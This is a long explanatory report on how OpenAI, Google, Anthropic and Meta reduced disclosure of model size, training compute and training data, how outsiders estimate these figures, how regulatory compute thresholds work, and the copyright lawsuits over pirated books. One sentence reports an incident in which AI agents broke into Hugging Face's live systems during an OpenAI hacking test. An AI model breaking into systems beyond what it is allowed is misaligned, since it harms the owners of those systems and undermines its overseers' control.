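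The promise was about private advice, however, so OpenAI could have kept it without leaving a public trace. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, part of which HackerNoon reproduces, Elon Musk claimed that only OpenAI and Microsoft knew GPT-4's internal details. But he was OpenAI's opponent in court, and he made the claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that he believed it without direct knowledge. It remains unsettled whether anyone else received the details and, if so, what they advised.

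### Google follows

In March 2023 Kambhampati told Vice that research on large models seemed to be entering a "proprietary" phase, with other companies following OpenAI's example. He found it ironic that the practice had begun with a company founded to be open rather than one like Apple.

In May 2023, within two months of GPT-4's launch, Google published a technical report on PaLM 2 that withheld the model's size and architecture. It had disclosed both for PaLM 13 months earlier. Google had since begun to commercialize PaLM, announcing in the week of GPT-4's launch that it would open the model to outside businesses and developers. OpenAI's decision also gave Google less reason to publish. DeepMind's case for Chinchilla had relied on the sizes and token counts that rivals published, but Google would now have been giving such numbers to a competitor that offered none in return.

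## Model size, architecture and training compute

After PaLM 2, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still published a document with each leading model, but they no longer gave its parameter count or training compute. When they mentioned these quantities, they mostly made comparisons, such as saying that a new model was the company's largest so far or had needed much less compute than an older one. Such comparisons don't give either model's size, so readers cannot use them in the 6 × parameters × tokens rule.

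### Gemini, Claude and GPT after GPT-4

Google's technical report on Gemini 1.0, from December 2023, covers three model sizes, Ultra, Pro and Nano. It gives parameter counts only for Nano, which runs on phones and comes in versions of 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters. Google disclosed that Ultra, which competed with GPT-4, is a transformer, accepts up to 32,000 tokens, and trained on a large fleet of TPUv4 chips in several data centres. Google also wrote that it chose the number of training tokens for its largest models by the method in the Chinchilla paper. That method gives about 20 tokens per parameter, so readers could have estimated Ultra's size from its token count, or the reverse, but the report gives neither number.

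The Gemini 1.5 report, published in early 2024, disclosed that Gemini 1.5 Pro is a mixture of experts, which means that parts of the network consist of parallel sub-networks and each token passes through only a few of them. The total parameter count of such a model determines how much memory it needs, while the number of parameters used for each token, called active parameters, determines the training compute. Google gave neither number. It did name the hardware, multiple pods of 4,096 TPUv4 chips each, and wrote that 1.5 Pro performed about as well as 1.0 Ultra with significantly less training compute.

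Gemini 2.5 (2025) is also a mixture of experts, and Google trained it on multiple pods of 8,960 newer chips, the TPUv5p. Google did not disclose the number of pods or the running time, so estimates of the training compute can vary widely. A TPUv5p can perform at most 459 trillion operations per second. At 40% of that speed, one pod would perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, two pods would perform about 2.6 × 10^25, and eight would perform about 10^26.

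Anthropic has never published a parameter count for a Claude model. Its Claude 2 model card (July 2023) describes the model as a transformer and names the training methods. The Claude 3 card (March 2024) adds that Anthropic trained on Amazon's and Google's cloud hardware, and lists the software frameworks it used. The names of the three Claude 3 models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, indicate only their relative size.

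Among Anthropic's model cards, the June 2024 addendum for Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closest to giving a compute figure. Anthropic's safety policy at the time called for a full round of tests once a model reached four times the "effective compute" of an earlier one, and the addendum said 3.5 Sonnet had not reached that threshold. Effective compute counts better methods as extra computation, so the statement puts no clear limit on the actual FLOP used. Outsiders also disagreed about what Anthropic was measuring. On one reading, two models have the same effective compute if Anthropic would predict the same performance from both. On another, Anthropic multiplies the actual FLOP by an efficiency factor, which it gets from test runs with an ideal balance of model size and training data. The two readings give different results for a small model with a very long training run.

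OpenAI's later documents are no more specific about size. The GPT-4o system card (2024) describes a single network that handles text, images and sound. OpenAI introduced GPT-4.5 (2025) as its largest model so far. The GPT-5 system card (2025) describes a router that sends each request either to a fast model or to one that reasons for longer, so GPT-5 has no single size.

| Document | Size and architecture | Hardware and compute |
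|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 (2023) | Transformer; 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters for Nano only | TPUv4 for Ultra, no chip count |
| Gemini 1.5 (2024) | Mixture of experts | Multiple pods of 4,096 TPUv4; "significantly less" compute than Ultra |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Mixture of experts | Multiple pods of 8,960 TPUv5p |
| Claude 2 (2023) | Transformer | No figures |
| Claude 3 (2024) | Three models in order of size | Amazon and Google cloud hardware |
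| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | No figures | Less than four times the "effective compute" of an earlier model |
| GPT-4o (2024) | One network for text, images and sound | No figures |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Several models and a router | No figures |

### How outsiders estimate the compute

Most public compute figures for these models come from Epoch AI, a research institute with a database of more than 3,700 AI models. It estimates a model's training compute in one of three main ways, depending on what the developer has disclosed.

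If a developer discloses a model's parameter count and number of training tokens, readers can estimate its training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 has 340 billion parameters and was trained on 9 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 340 billion × 9 trillion, or about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula uses only the active parameters. The estimate should be accurate to within about 25%, judging by the different totals DeepMind published for Gopher.

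The next method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × running time

Utilisation is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that the training run achieves, and outsiders usually have to assume a value for it. Epoch AI used this method to estimate that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 67 times the total for GPT-3. It labels the estimate low-precision.

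The two calculations give the same result when applied to a leak about GPT-4. In July 2023 the newsletter SemiAnalysis published what it presented as the model's specifications, which OpenAI has never confirmed. They describe a mixture of experts with about 1.8 trillion parameters, about 280 billion of them active for each token, trained on about 13 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion = 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The leak also describes a training run on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, at 32% to 36% of their peak of 312 trillion operations per second. The midpoints of those ranges also give 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

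The match shows that the leaked figures are consistent with each other but doesn't confirm them, because both calculations rely on the same leak, and whoever compiled it could have derived some of the numbers from others. The leaked total parameter count is also well above the 1.1 trillion that outside researchers had inferred from OpenAI's loss chart.

Sometimes the only clue to a model's training compute is what the training run cost. Dividing that cost by the hourly rental price of a chip gives the number of chip-hours, which the hardware formula converts to FLOP. In early 2025 Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model. From the cost, Epoch AI estimates that training used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold range.

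An estimate of a model's training compute can also depend on a figure that another developer has not disclosed. The start-up Inflection reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24 floating-point operations, less than the 10^25 Inflection had reported for its previous, weaker model. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate for Inflection-2.5 to 10^25.

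#### Reading compute off test scores

When a developer discloses neither size nor hardware, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each available benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to training compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the model's score, and takes the median of these estimates across benchmarks.

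To test the method, Epoch AI removed models with known compute from the data and estimated their compute as if it were unknown. For the last three rows, it removed the whole Llama-3 family at once.

| Model removed | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error (factor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 too high |
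| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 too high |
| Llama-3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 too low |
| Llama-3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 too low |
| Llama-3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 too high |
| Llama-3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 too high |

The method's average error is a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it gives an estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. An error of average size would put the true figure at about 1.6 × 10^25 or 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and an error of a factor of 5.0 would put it at about 7 × 10^24 or 1.8 × 10^26.

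The method is also likely to overestimate compute, because it assumes that the unknown model uses compute as efficiently as the reference models do. If the developer has found better training techniques, the model will score higher for the same compute. Epoch AI tried to limit this bias by using only reference models at least as efficient as the Llama-3 family. It still declined to use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because that model came out later than the others and had probably benefited from further progress.

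Epoch AI also did not use test scores to estimate training compute for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. These models do extra computation while they answer, which raises their scores without a larger training run. This method had been the last resort for models whose developers disclosed nothing, and it stopped being usable just as the leading developers moved to reasoning models.

#### Guessing size from the servers

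Parameter counts are harder to estimate than compute, and there is less evidence to base the estimates on. One approach is to work from the memory of the machines that run the finished model, since the parameters have to fit in it. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *my picture of the present in ai*, estimates that Claude Opus 4 might have about 3 trillion parameters in total if Anthropic designed it for racks of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, which have 6 terabytes of fast memory each. At one byte per parameter, the model would take up half the rack's memory. The discussion also estimates that GPT-5 might have between 300 and 900 billion parameters, assuming OpenAI wanted it to run on Nvidia servers with as little as 0.64 terabytes. Both estimates depend on knowing which machine the developer designed for, and a company can also spread a model over several machines or store each parameter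 in less space.

#### How often developers give the number

Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, from about mid-2025, has 33 entries. It describes only the total for Inflection-2 as directly reported. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the entries, including three video generators, and Epoch AI marks all 19 as low-precision or speculative. For eight of them it gives no figure, only the judgement that the model probably passed 10^25 FLOP. All nine high-precision entries belong to other developers. Epoch AI could not determine whether a further 22 models passed the threshold.

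The record had become worse by the end of 2026. In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, published on December 7 by the statistics publication Our World in Data, Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) warn that Epoch AI's indirect estimates, which make up most of the available figures, can be off by a factor of 30 or more. The average error in Epoch AI's test was a factor of 2.2, but that test covered a single method and used models with published compute. The factor of 30 allows for models about which almost nothing is known.

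Ritchie's companion article, *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (2026), adds that half of the models have no estimate of any kind. The gaps are mostly among the leading models. On her timeline of leading models, none has a figure directly from its developer, and almost none from the past year has even a rough estimate. In 2023, outsiders could debate whether GPT-4 had used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but they have no such figure for most of its successors.

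### What Anthropic disclosed in 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives some figures on how the company uses computing power internally. The allocation of compute is one of three measurements in the article, alongside how much of Anthropic's research AI carries out and how well people oversee its AI agents. The article followed an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down together. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as saying that it included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and could therefore matter in any agreed slowdown.

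*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026 went to safety research. Within the research that AI led, the share was about 12%. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative because it did not count work that improves both capability and safety, or the compute that runs its safety filters. It also notes that safety research often needs less compute than training a leading model, so the share of compute understates the effort.

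A reader cannot convert these percentages into FLOP without the total, and they don't show how much compute any one model used. A single week may also be atypical, for instance if a large training run was under way. 박정환's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the proposal, says outsiders could check the percentages only if Anthropic published its definition of each category and someone reran its classifier on a random sample of the work.

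#### Under 10^26 FLOP

Anthropic told Mollick in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the same was true of most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records. His article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), was mainly meant to publish Anthropic's pretraining loss in reply to OpenAI, which had published its own curve in November. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports the compute disclosure.

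He attributes this to better algorithms, which he says have contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the article, Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did nothing to slow its research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

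Anthropic's spending makes a training run of 10^26 FLOP plausible. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If an Nvidia H100 chip costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, less than 2% of that quarter's spending. The real cost may be quite different, but even five times as much would be only about 7% of the quarter's spending.

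Epoch AI can estimate how much computing power each leading developer uses in total, and describes its method in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). But that total includes compute for answering customers' requests as well as for research, and developers have kept secret how much goes to each model.

#### Why Anthropic accepted the cost

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained on X why the company had disclosed this. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he acknowledged that companies usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons and that departing from this practice had a downside for Anthropic, but he thought the subject had become too important for the secrecy to continue. Ilya Sutskever had given competition as OpenAI's main reason for withholding GPT-4's details in 2023. McCandlish accepted that this reason still applied, but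 judged that informing regulators mattered more.

McCandlish was concerned that lawmakers use the size of a training run to decide which models to regulate. If capable models need less compute than lawmakers assume, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP will miss some of them. He argued that relying on this threshold alone had already left one incident outside the rules, in which a group of AI agents broke into the live systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test of hacking ability. He also expected AI to do more of the research on algorithms, which could speed up progress without larger training runs.

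The disclosure helped competitors, but probably only a little. They learned that they could reach the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, which is useful to a company deciding how large a run to pay for. They did not learn the total for any particular model, or the methods that made this efficiency possible. Anthropic had been much more protective a month earlier, when the evaluation group METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

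The disclosure also makes Anthropic look good, since a company that reaches the frontier with less compute seems more skilled than its rivals. McCandlish believed Anthropic trained more efficiently than its competitors, though he admitted that he could not see their data. Anthropic had been proposing since June to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, but he expected this change to cover more Claude models and to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

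#### The effect on outside estimates

McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude, as would be expected from methods that assume ordinary efficiency. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4 was 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, with a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. McCandlish's statement does not cover that model, because it came out in 2025. Still, if many of the models that followed it stayed below 10^26 FLOP, the lower half of the range now looks more likely.

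The next day on LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted McCandlish's one-sentence clarification that the figure includes post-training, so Anthropic had not stayed below 10^26 by leaving reinforcement learning out of the count. In response, Vladimir Nesov, who regularly estimates the size of leading models, revised his figures for the Claude Opus 4 series.

| Nesov's guess for Claude Opus 4.x | Before the statement | After |
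|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Tokens (first row × second row) | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Compute by the 6 × parameters × tokens rule | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Equivalent number of H100 chips | 50,000 | 25,000 |

Nesov's estimate of the compute fell to a quarter, but his estimate of the number of chips fell only to half, because he had assumed that Anthropic trained with 8-bit numbers and now thinks it used 16-bit numbers. An H100 processes 16-bit numbers at about half the speed, so a run with the same number of FLOP needs about twice the hardware. His estimates also have to fit the price of using the model and a plausible profit margin, so when he changed the compute estimate, he also had to adjust his assumptions about how efficiently the chips run.

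Nesov also pointed to the word "most". Anthropic's largest models of 2026, the Mythos and Fable series, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP without making the statement false, and he thinks Opus 5.5 probably did as well. Outsiders may therefore still have no upper limit on training compute for the models that matter most for safety.

### The number in law

Lawmakers adopted training compute as a regulatory threshold because it is easy to define and developers know it before anyone has tested the model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider has extra duties, such as testing for serious risks and reporting incidents. California's SB 53, from 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE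 Act also uses 10^26, according to 机器之心.

Outside estimates are too rough to show which side of these thresholds a model is on. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the wider error range for compute runs from 7 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, from below the European threshold to above the Californian one. A journalist or rival who suspected that a company had wrongly treated a model as exempt could not prove it from public information.

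The same uncertainty affects forecasts of how many models the laws will cover. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. These forecasts depend on how fast training runs grow. If other developers improve their models without larger runs, as Kaplan describes, the estimates could prove too high, especially the one for 10^26 FLOP, and the laws would cover fewer of the most capable models than lawmakers intended.

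The problem also affects proposals for international agreements that would enforce a slowdown by monitoring large groups of chips. backslashN took Anthropic's statement as bad news for such agreements, because a smaller, unmonitored group might be enough to train a dangerous model. Nesov was less pessimistic. He argued that if the first Fable model needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. His argument depends on the model's total training compute, which Anthropic has not published.

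#### What regulators can see

None of these laws requires developers to publish each model's total training compute. In Europe, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model meets the 10^25 condition. It must also keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. This documentation covers the same kind of information as the GPT-3 paper, including the architecture, number of parameters, training compute, training time and energy used, but officials must protect any trade secrets in it. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. The list shows only which models qualified, and some may not have met the compute condition because the Commission can also add models for other reasons.

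SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies, and a report when they release a new frontier model, but the report does not have to include the total training compute. These requirements apply only above a compute threshold, and the public has to trust the developer's own count of the compute used.

Regulators can therefore obtain the kind of training compute figures that OpenAI published in an appendix in 2020, but outside researchers do not have them. Reporting only to regulators partly answers the objection that disclosure helps competitors, since rivals cannot see the figures. It also means that developers cannot claim the figures would be hard to produce. Ritchie argues that companies already know their totals because of regulatory reporting and could publish them the same day.

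Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler want the totals because they would help show how fast AI can advance. If progress comes mainly from larger training runs, shortages of chips and electricity may slow it. If it comes mainly from better methods, those limits matter less, and governments could have little time to react. Companies would count FLOP in different ways, as a reader of Ritchie's article objected, but the Gopher totals suggest that this is a small problem compared with estimates that can be wrong by a factor of 30.

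Kaplan has answered their question for Anthropic, saying that better methods have mattered more. Testing that claim would require comparing each model's total training compute with its performance, but Anthropic has published only an upper limit on compute for most of its models.

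## Training data

Leading developers still publish something about their training data, but much less than they did in 2020. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had a table listing five sources and each one's share of the training. For GPT-4, OpenAI replaced the table with a sentence about public and licensed data, and Google and Anthropic have written similar passages about their models. Since then, European and Californian laws have required longer documents, and by the summer of 2026 all three companies had published some. These add a few facts but still don't name most of the sources or give any shares.

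### From a table to a sentence

Google's PaLM 2 report, from May 2023, lists web documents, books, code, mathematics and conversations. The Gemini 1.0 report lists web documents, books, code, images, audio and video. Google said it chose Gemini's data mixture by testing combinations on smaller models, and gave more weight to some specialised data towards the end of training. It did not publish the share of each data source in Gemini's mixture, although DeepMind had published the shares for Gopher after running the same kind of test.

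Anthropic's Claude 3 model card (2024) gives more detail about how the company collected data. Anthropic wrote that its crawler, the program that gathers web pages, did not access password-protected pages and followed robots.txt, a file in which website owners list the pages crawlers should not visit.

By late 2025, statements about training data had become formulaic. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), a commentary by a European group that works on open access to knowledge, reprints three of them in full. OpenAI's statement for GPT-5 is one sentence, beginning "Like OpenAI's other models". The table compares the main data statements from several documents.

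| Document | Kinds of source | Customers' data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 report (2023) | Public data and licensed data | Not mentioned |
| Gemini 1.0 report (2023) | Web documents, books, code, images, audio, video | Not mentioned |
| Claude 3 card (2024) | Public web, third parties, paid contractors, data made by Anthropic | Not used |
| Claude 4 card (2025) | The same, plus users | Used if the user had opted in |
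| GPT-5 card (2025) | Public internet, partners, users, human trainers and researchers | Used |
| Gemini 3 Pro card (2025) | Public datasets, crawled pages, licensed data, users, Google's own operations and staff, AI-generated data | Used, subject to Google's terms and user controls |

None of these statements names a data source or gives proportions of the data or the number of tokens. Stanford CRFM's 2024 scorecard gave developers credit for disclosing data sources only if they named websites, databases or suppliers. It did not accept phrases such as "sourced from the Internet".

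The column on customers' data is the most useful part of the table because it shows a change in practice. Anthropic at first did not train on customers' conversations, then used those of people who had opted in. In September 2025 it began using customers' conversations unless they opted out (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*).

Many documents also give a cut-off date, when the training data ends. In 2023, two researchers outside OpenAI, Narayanan and Kapoor, used GPT-4's cut-off date to show that the model had memorised programming problems. The date is less useful now. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5, which came out on July 23, 2026, gives July 2026 as the latest date for "some data" and states that the cut-off varies between datasets. A tester can no longer assume that a question from early 2026 is new to the model or that one from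 2024 is not.

### Meta's Llama reports

The change is clearest in Meta's Llama models, because Meta published a long research paper with each of the first three generations. The models are open-weight, meaning people can download the parameters, so Meta had less to hide than a company that only sells access. The first paper, *LLaMA* by Touvron and colleagues, came out in February 2023, less than three weeks before GPT-4. Its data table is as specific as GPT-3's.

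| Source | Share of training | Passes over the source | Size on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 67% | 1.10 | 3.3 terabytes |
| C4 | 15% | 1.06 | 783 gigabytes |
| GitHub | 4.5% | 0.64 | 328 gigabytes |
| Wikipedia | 4.5% | 2.45 | 83 gigabytes |
| Books | 4.5% | 2.23 | 85 gigabytes |
| ArXiv papers | 2.5% | 1.06 | 92 gigabytes |
| Stack Exchange | 2% | 1.03 | 78 gigabytes |

The passes are counted over a training run of 1.4 trillion tokens. The books therefore supplied about 63 billion tokens, from a collection of about 28 billion that the model was trained on slightly more than twice. Meta also named the collections, which OpenAI had not done for GPT-3. Meta used Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, and Books3, part of a public dataset called the Pile. Within two months, the start-up Together and its partners had followed the table to build RedPajama, an open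 copy of the training set.

Five months later, the Llama 2 paper had no such table. Meta described the data as 2 trillion tokens from a new mix of publicly available sources, with none from Meta's own products. It removed sites known to hold a lot of personal information and sampled more heavily from the most factual sources, but did not name either. The paper does break the data down by language, and almost 90% is English.

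The Llama 3 paper of July 2024 gives shares again, but for kinds of content. Of 15.6 trillion tokens, about half were general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code (about 2.7 trillion tokens) and 8% text in other languages. The paper does not identify whose code Meta used. Meta wrote much more about processing. It removed duplicates by keeping one version of each web address, then dropping near-identical documents, then deleting any line that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. It also had Llama 2 judge the quality of sample pages and trained smaller, faster classifiers to copy those judgements.

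Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the three papers against a fixed list of criteria and found the same pattern. The Llama 3.1 paper regained credit for describing how the data was processed but lost all credit for describing how Meta acquired it. They also found a smaller loss, in that Llama 2's paper earned credit for addressing the use of user data and the mix of languages, and Llama 3.1's did not.

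The order in which these details disappeared hints at the motive. With Llama 3, Meta published its filters but not its list of sources, which fits a worry about the people who owned the text better than a worry about competitors. A company worried mainly about competitors would be expected to protect its filters, which are hard to devise, more than a list that includes Wikipedia and GitHub.

### Books and the courts

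On July 7, 2023, the writers Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Christopher Golden sued Meta for copyright infringement in *Kadrey v. Meta*. They could name Books3, a dataset known to hold about 196,000 books from a pirate site, because the Llama paper had named it. The lawyers who had sued OpenAI on June 28 had less to go on, since the GPT-3 paper called its two book collections only Books1 and Books2. They estimated from the paper's token counts that Books2 held about 294,000 titles, and argued that only "shadow libraries", sites that offer pirated books, had ever had that many.

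Evidence from the lawsuits later showed that OpenAI had downloaded the books in Books1 and Books2 from Library Genesis, one of the largest shadow libraries, as the lawyers had guessed. OpenAI's lawyers told the authors suing the company that it had stopped training on the two sets in late 2021 and deleted them around mid-2022 because it was no longer using them. When the authors asked for more detail, OpenAI argued that its reasons were confidential legal advice. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over internal messages about the deletion, ruling that it could not give a reason and then keep that reason secret.

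The deletion came about a year before the first lawsuit by authors. The company could have deleted the files because it had noticed a legal risk or because it was clearing out old ones, so the deletion is weak evidence about why the GPT-4 report described its data so vaguely.

The evidence against Meta is much more direct. Internal messages that the court unsealed in early 2025 show that Meta's AI group got approval to train Llama 3 on Library Genesis after taking the question to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. Under conditions listed in an internal email, staff were to remove files clearly marked as pirated, and Meta would not disclose that it had used the collection. The reasons Meta gave for keeping the source from the public were legal and political. The email warned that press coverage of a dataset Meta knew to be pirated could weaken its position with regulators.

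In 2023 Meta could not have counted on winning the case, but it did win in June 2025, when Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that its training on the books was fair use, an exception to copyright in American law. He said his ruling rested on these authors' weak evidence of harm to the market for their books, and that other authors might win.

*Bartz v. Anthropic*, which authors filed in August 2024, shows how much money was at stake. In the same month that Meta won, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, and so was scanning print copies that Anthropic had bought. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than 7 million pirated copies between 2021 and 2022 and kept them in a permanent library, and he ruled that this was not fair use. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*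 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) puts the settlement at $1.5 billion. It covered about 480,000 books, or roughly $3,000 per book.

The dates limit how much the lawsuits themselves can explain.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | OpenAI lists Books1 and Books2 in the GPT-3 paper without saying what they are |
| Mid-2022 | OpenAI deletes both |
| November 2022 | Programmers sue GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over an AI coding tool |
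| January 2023 | Artists sue the image company Stability AI |
| February 2023 | Meta names Books3 in the first Llama paper |
| March 2023 | OpenAI withholds its data sources for GPT-4 |
| May 2023 | Google lists only kinds of data for PaLM 2 |
| June 28, 2023 | Authors sue OpenAI |
| July 7, 2023 | Authors sue Meta |
| July 18, 2023 | Meta publishes the Llama 2 paper without a table of sources |
| August 2024 | Authors sue Anthropic |

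OpenAI and Google had stopped naming their sources before the first authors sued, and Anthropic had never named any for Claude. Only Llama 2 was released after authors had sued its developer, and it came out just eleven days later, which is enough time to remove a table but very little in which to change a policy. The authors' suits therefore can't have caused most of the secrecy, but the expectation of them could have. OpenAI was already a defendant in the programmers' case when it released GPT-4, and both OpenAI and Anthropic knew where their books had come from. Documents prove that legal risk shaped Meta's disclosure, at least for Llama 3. OpenAI and Anthropic had a strong motive to withhold their sources, but there is no comparable document for either company.

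### Licences and curation

Developers give other reasons. Sutskever told The Verge in 2023 that training data is technology, and Elon Musk's company xAI has since argued this in detail in a lawsuit against California. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026), xAI argued that developers spend a lot of time and money finding good data, and that making them share what they found would "eviscerate" trade secrets.

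Open Future takes nearly the opposite view. It thinks that all the large developers train on essentially the same public text, which is everything they can get, and that proper disclosure would show nearly identical lists and reveal no real secrets. On this view, companies disclose little partly because they are reluctant to admit how similar their data is.

Both arguments can be right, but about different kinds of data. Google would learn very little about OpenAI from a list of popular websites. A competitor would learn more from the details of data that a company commissions. For example, OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra mentions examples of office work that experienced professionals created for the company, and knowing which professions and tasks they covered would help a competitor decide what data to buy next. This is a good reason to withhold the details of commissioned data, but it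 doesn't explain why a developer can't list the web domains it crawls.

Licensing is a weaker reason for withholding details of training data than it seems, because contracts often keep prices and terms confidential but the deals themselves are rarely secret. OpenAI has announced its agreements with the Associated Press, Axel Springer and News Corp. Licences also create a different problem for AI companies. In messages that came out in the Kadrey case, a Meta employee said that licensing even one book would make it harder for Meta to argue that it could use all the others for free.

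OpenAI's wording has changed in a way that fits this concern. The GPT-4 report mentioned data "licensed from third-party providers". On the European form for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ticked "Other", rather than yes or no, when asked whether it had commercial licences with rightsholders. It explained that it has "broad partnerships", which may include access to non-public archives, and that it doesn't enter partnerships solely to get public data.

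### The European summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of any general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content, using a template from the European Commission. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary is meant to make training data more transparent and to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights. The Commission calls the template a "common minimal baseline" on the web page for its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

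The template asks for:

- a size band for each type of data, such as text or images
- the names of large public datasets
- whether the provider has licences or private datasets
- the name and behaviour of its crawlers, with the dates of crawling
- the most relevant domain names it crawled
- any use of customers' data or AI-generated data

It doesn't cover the share of training that came from each source, so readers would learn less about that from even a perfect answer than from the tables for GPT-3 and Llama 1.

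The size bands are very wide. The three for text are divided at 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would fall in the middle band, and so would a dataset thirty times as large. OpenAI and Anthropic have both selected the top band for their 2026 models. Nesov's two guesses for the Claude Opus 4 series, 27 trillion and 78 trillion tokens, would also both fall in that band. Maynard, who compiles the summaries into a dataset, concludes that the template prevents any single summary from revealing much.

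The template's most demanding question asks for the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content the provider took from them, which for a large crawl would be a very long list. Soon after the template came out, Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, pointed out that the Commission had not made clear whether the 10% applied to each type of data or to all data combined, or how to measure the amount. He warned that developers could use the vagueness to disclose less.

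#### A year of waiting

The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025. The Commission's AI Office could not enforce it until a year later, and models already on the market have until August 2, 2027 to comply, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* predicted that developers would use the year without enforcement to delay.

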